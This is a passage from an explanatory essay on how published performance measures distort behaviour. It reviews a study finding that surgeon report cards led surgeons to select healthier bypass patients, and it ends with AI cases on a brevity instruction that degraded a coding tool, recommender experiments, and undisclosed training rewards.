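They also compared bypass patients with heart attack patients. Surgeons can usually choose whom to accept for bypass surgery, but heart attacks are emergencies, so surgeons don't choose which of those patients are admitted. If only the bypass patients became healthier, selection is a likely explanation. The table shows how each group's average hospital spending in the year before admission, the main measure of illness, changed between 1990 and 1994.

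| Patients | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |
| Heart attack | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |

After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that publishing report cards lowered the level of prior illness among bypass patients by about 4% to 5%. They also cite a supporting survey, in which 63% of heart surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards and 59% of cardiologists reported more difficulty finding a surgeon for severely ill patients.

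The team followed all heart attack patients, including those who never had surgery, to find out whether patients suffered. It counted patients as sicker if they had been in hospital during the previous year. The next table gives the estimated effects within a year, in percentage points. The ranges depend on whether the New York report cards are assumed to have taken effect in 1991 or 1993.

| Outcome | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
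|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.8 to +1.4 | −0.1 to +0.2 |
| Angioplasty (widening an artery with a balloon) | −1.0 to −1.7 | −1.5 to −1.7 |
| Return to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Return to hospital with another heart attack | −0.1 to −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Death | +0.1 to +0.4 | +0.4 to +0.8 |

The increase in heart failure among sicker patients is large compared with the usual rate for all patients, which was about 9.4%. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because only the highest estimate was statistically significant. Average hospital spending rose by about 4%. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

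Earlier studies of New York had reached the opposite conclusion. One, by Peterson and colleagues, found that the death rate within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to other states. Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall, of about one point over a year, when they looked only at patients who had the surgery, but they attributed it to the choice of patients for surgery.

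A surgeon's published death rate can improve while patients do worse. In a hypothetical example, 10% of sick patients die if they have surgery and 15% if they don't, while 2% of healthy patients die either way. A surgeon who operates on 50 of each has 6 deaths in 100 operations. If the surgeon replaces 30 of the sick patients with healthy ones, the death rate falls from 6% to 3.6%, but about 4.5 of the 30 rejected patients die instead of 3.

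But selection does not fully explain the harm that Dranove and colleagues found. Sicker heart attack patients were about as likely as before to have bypass surgery, and their use of angioplasty fell by at most 1.7 points. Even if every missing angioplasty had led to a case of heart failure, that would not account for a rise of 2.1 points. The researchers point to delays in treatment, which did increase, and to other changes in care that their data did not cover. This is plausible, but the link between turning patients away and the worse results is therefore partly a guess.

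Only two states published such report cards, so another change affecting sicker heart patients there at the same time could be mistaken for an effect of publication. When Dranove and colleagues repeated the analysis with only three nearby states for comparison, the rise in heart failure among sicker patients remained, but the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant.

The report cards also had a benefit. Teaching hospitals in the two states began to treat sicker heart attack patients, which suggests that patients who needed the best care became more likely to get it. The data cover at most the first four years of publication, which is too short for weak surgeons to leave the field or for others to improve much.

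Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, so that a surgeon can't improve the figures by declining to operate. California and Wisconsin already reported deaths by illness. The team found no robust evidence that this changed who received treatment, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 points. The test is weak because California's report cards began in the last year of the data and both states used less detailed records.

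### Several changes at once

Evidence from companies often lacks the public measure and known starting date that the surgeon study had. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on complaints that its programming tool, Claude Code, had got worse. One of three causes was an instruction to be brief, which, according to InfoQ (2026), limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in its final reply. Although this was an instruction rather than a reward, it put similar pressure on length.

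Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran broader tests, found a 3% drop, and withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it. The other two causes were a change to the default amount of reasoning and a software bug. The three affected different users at different times, so the company at first had trouble telling the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic attributed the damage to the instruction combined with other prompt changes, so a length limit alone may not cause a 3% drop.

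Random assignment does not always solve this problem. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a Netflix experiment in which a control group kept an old version of the recommender while everyone else received all the improvements made during the period. This design can measure the combined effect of the improvements on what people watch, but not the effect of each one.

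When a company keeps its training reward secret, outsiders also can't tell whether the reward omitted a quantity that changed or gave it too little weight, so they don't know whether the fix is to add a term or increase an existing weight. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models with rewards they published, but those models were much smaller than the ones most people use.

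Published cases are also not a fair sample. Much of the evidence on abstention and length comes from researchers who propose a remedy and so have a reason to show the older reward failing. A company whose length penalty shortened answers without any loss has little reason to publish the result, so these cases can't show how often such penalties do harm.
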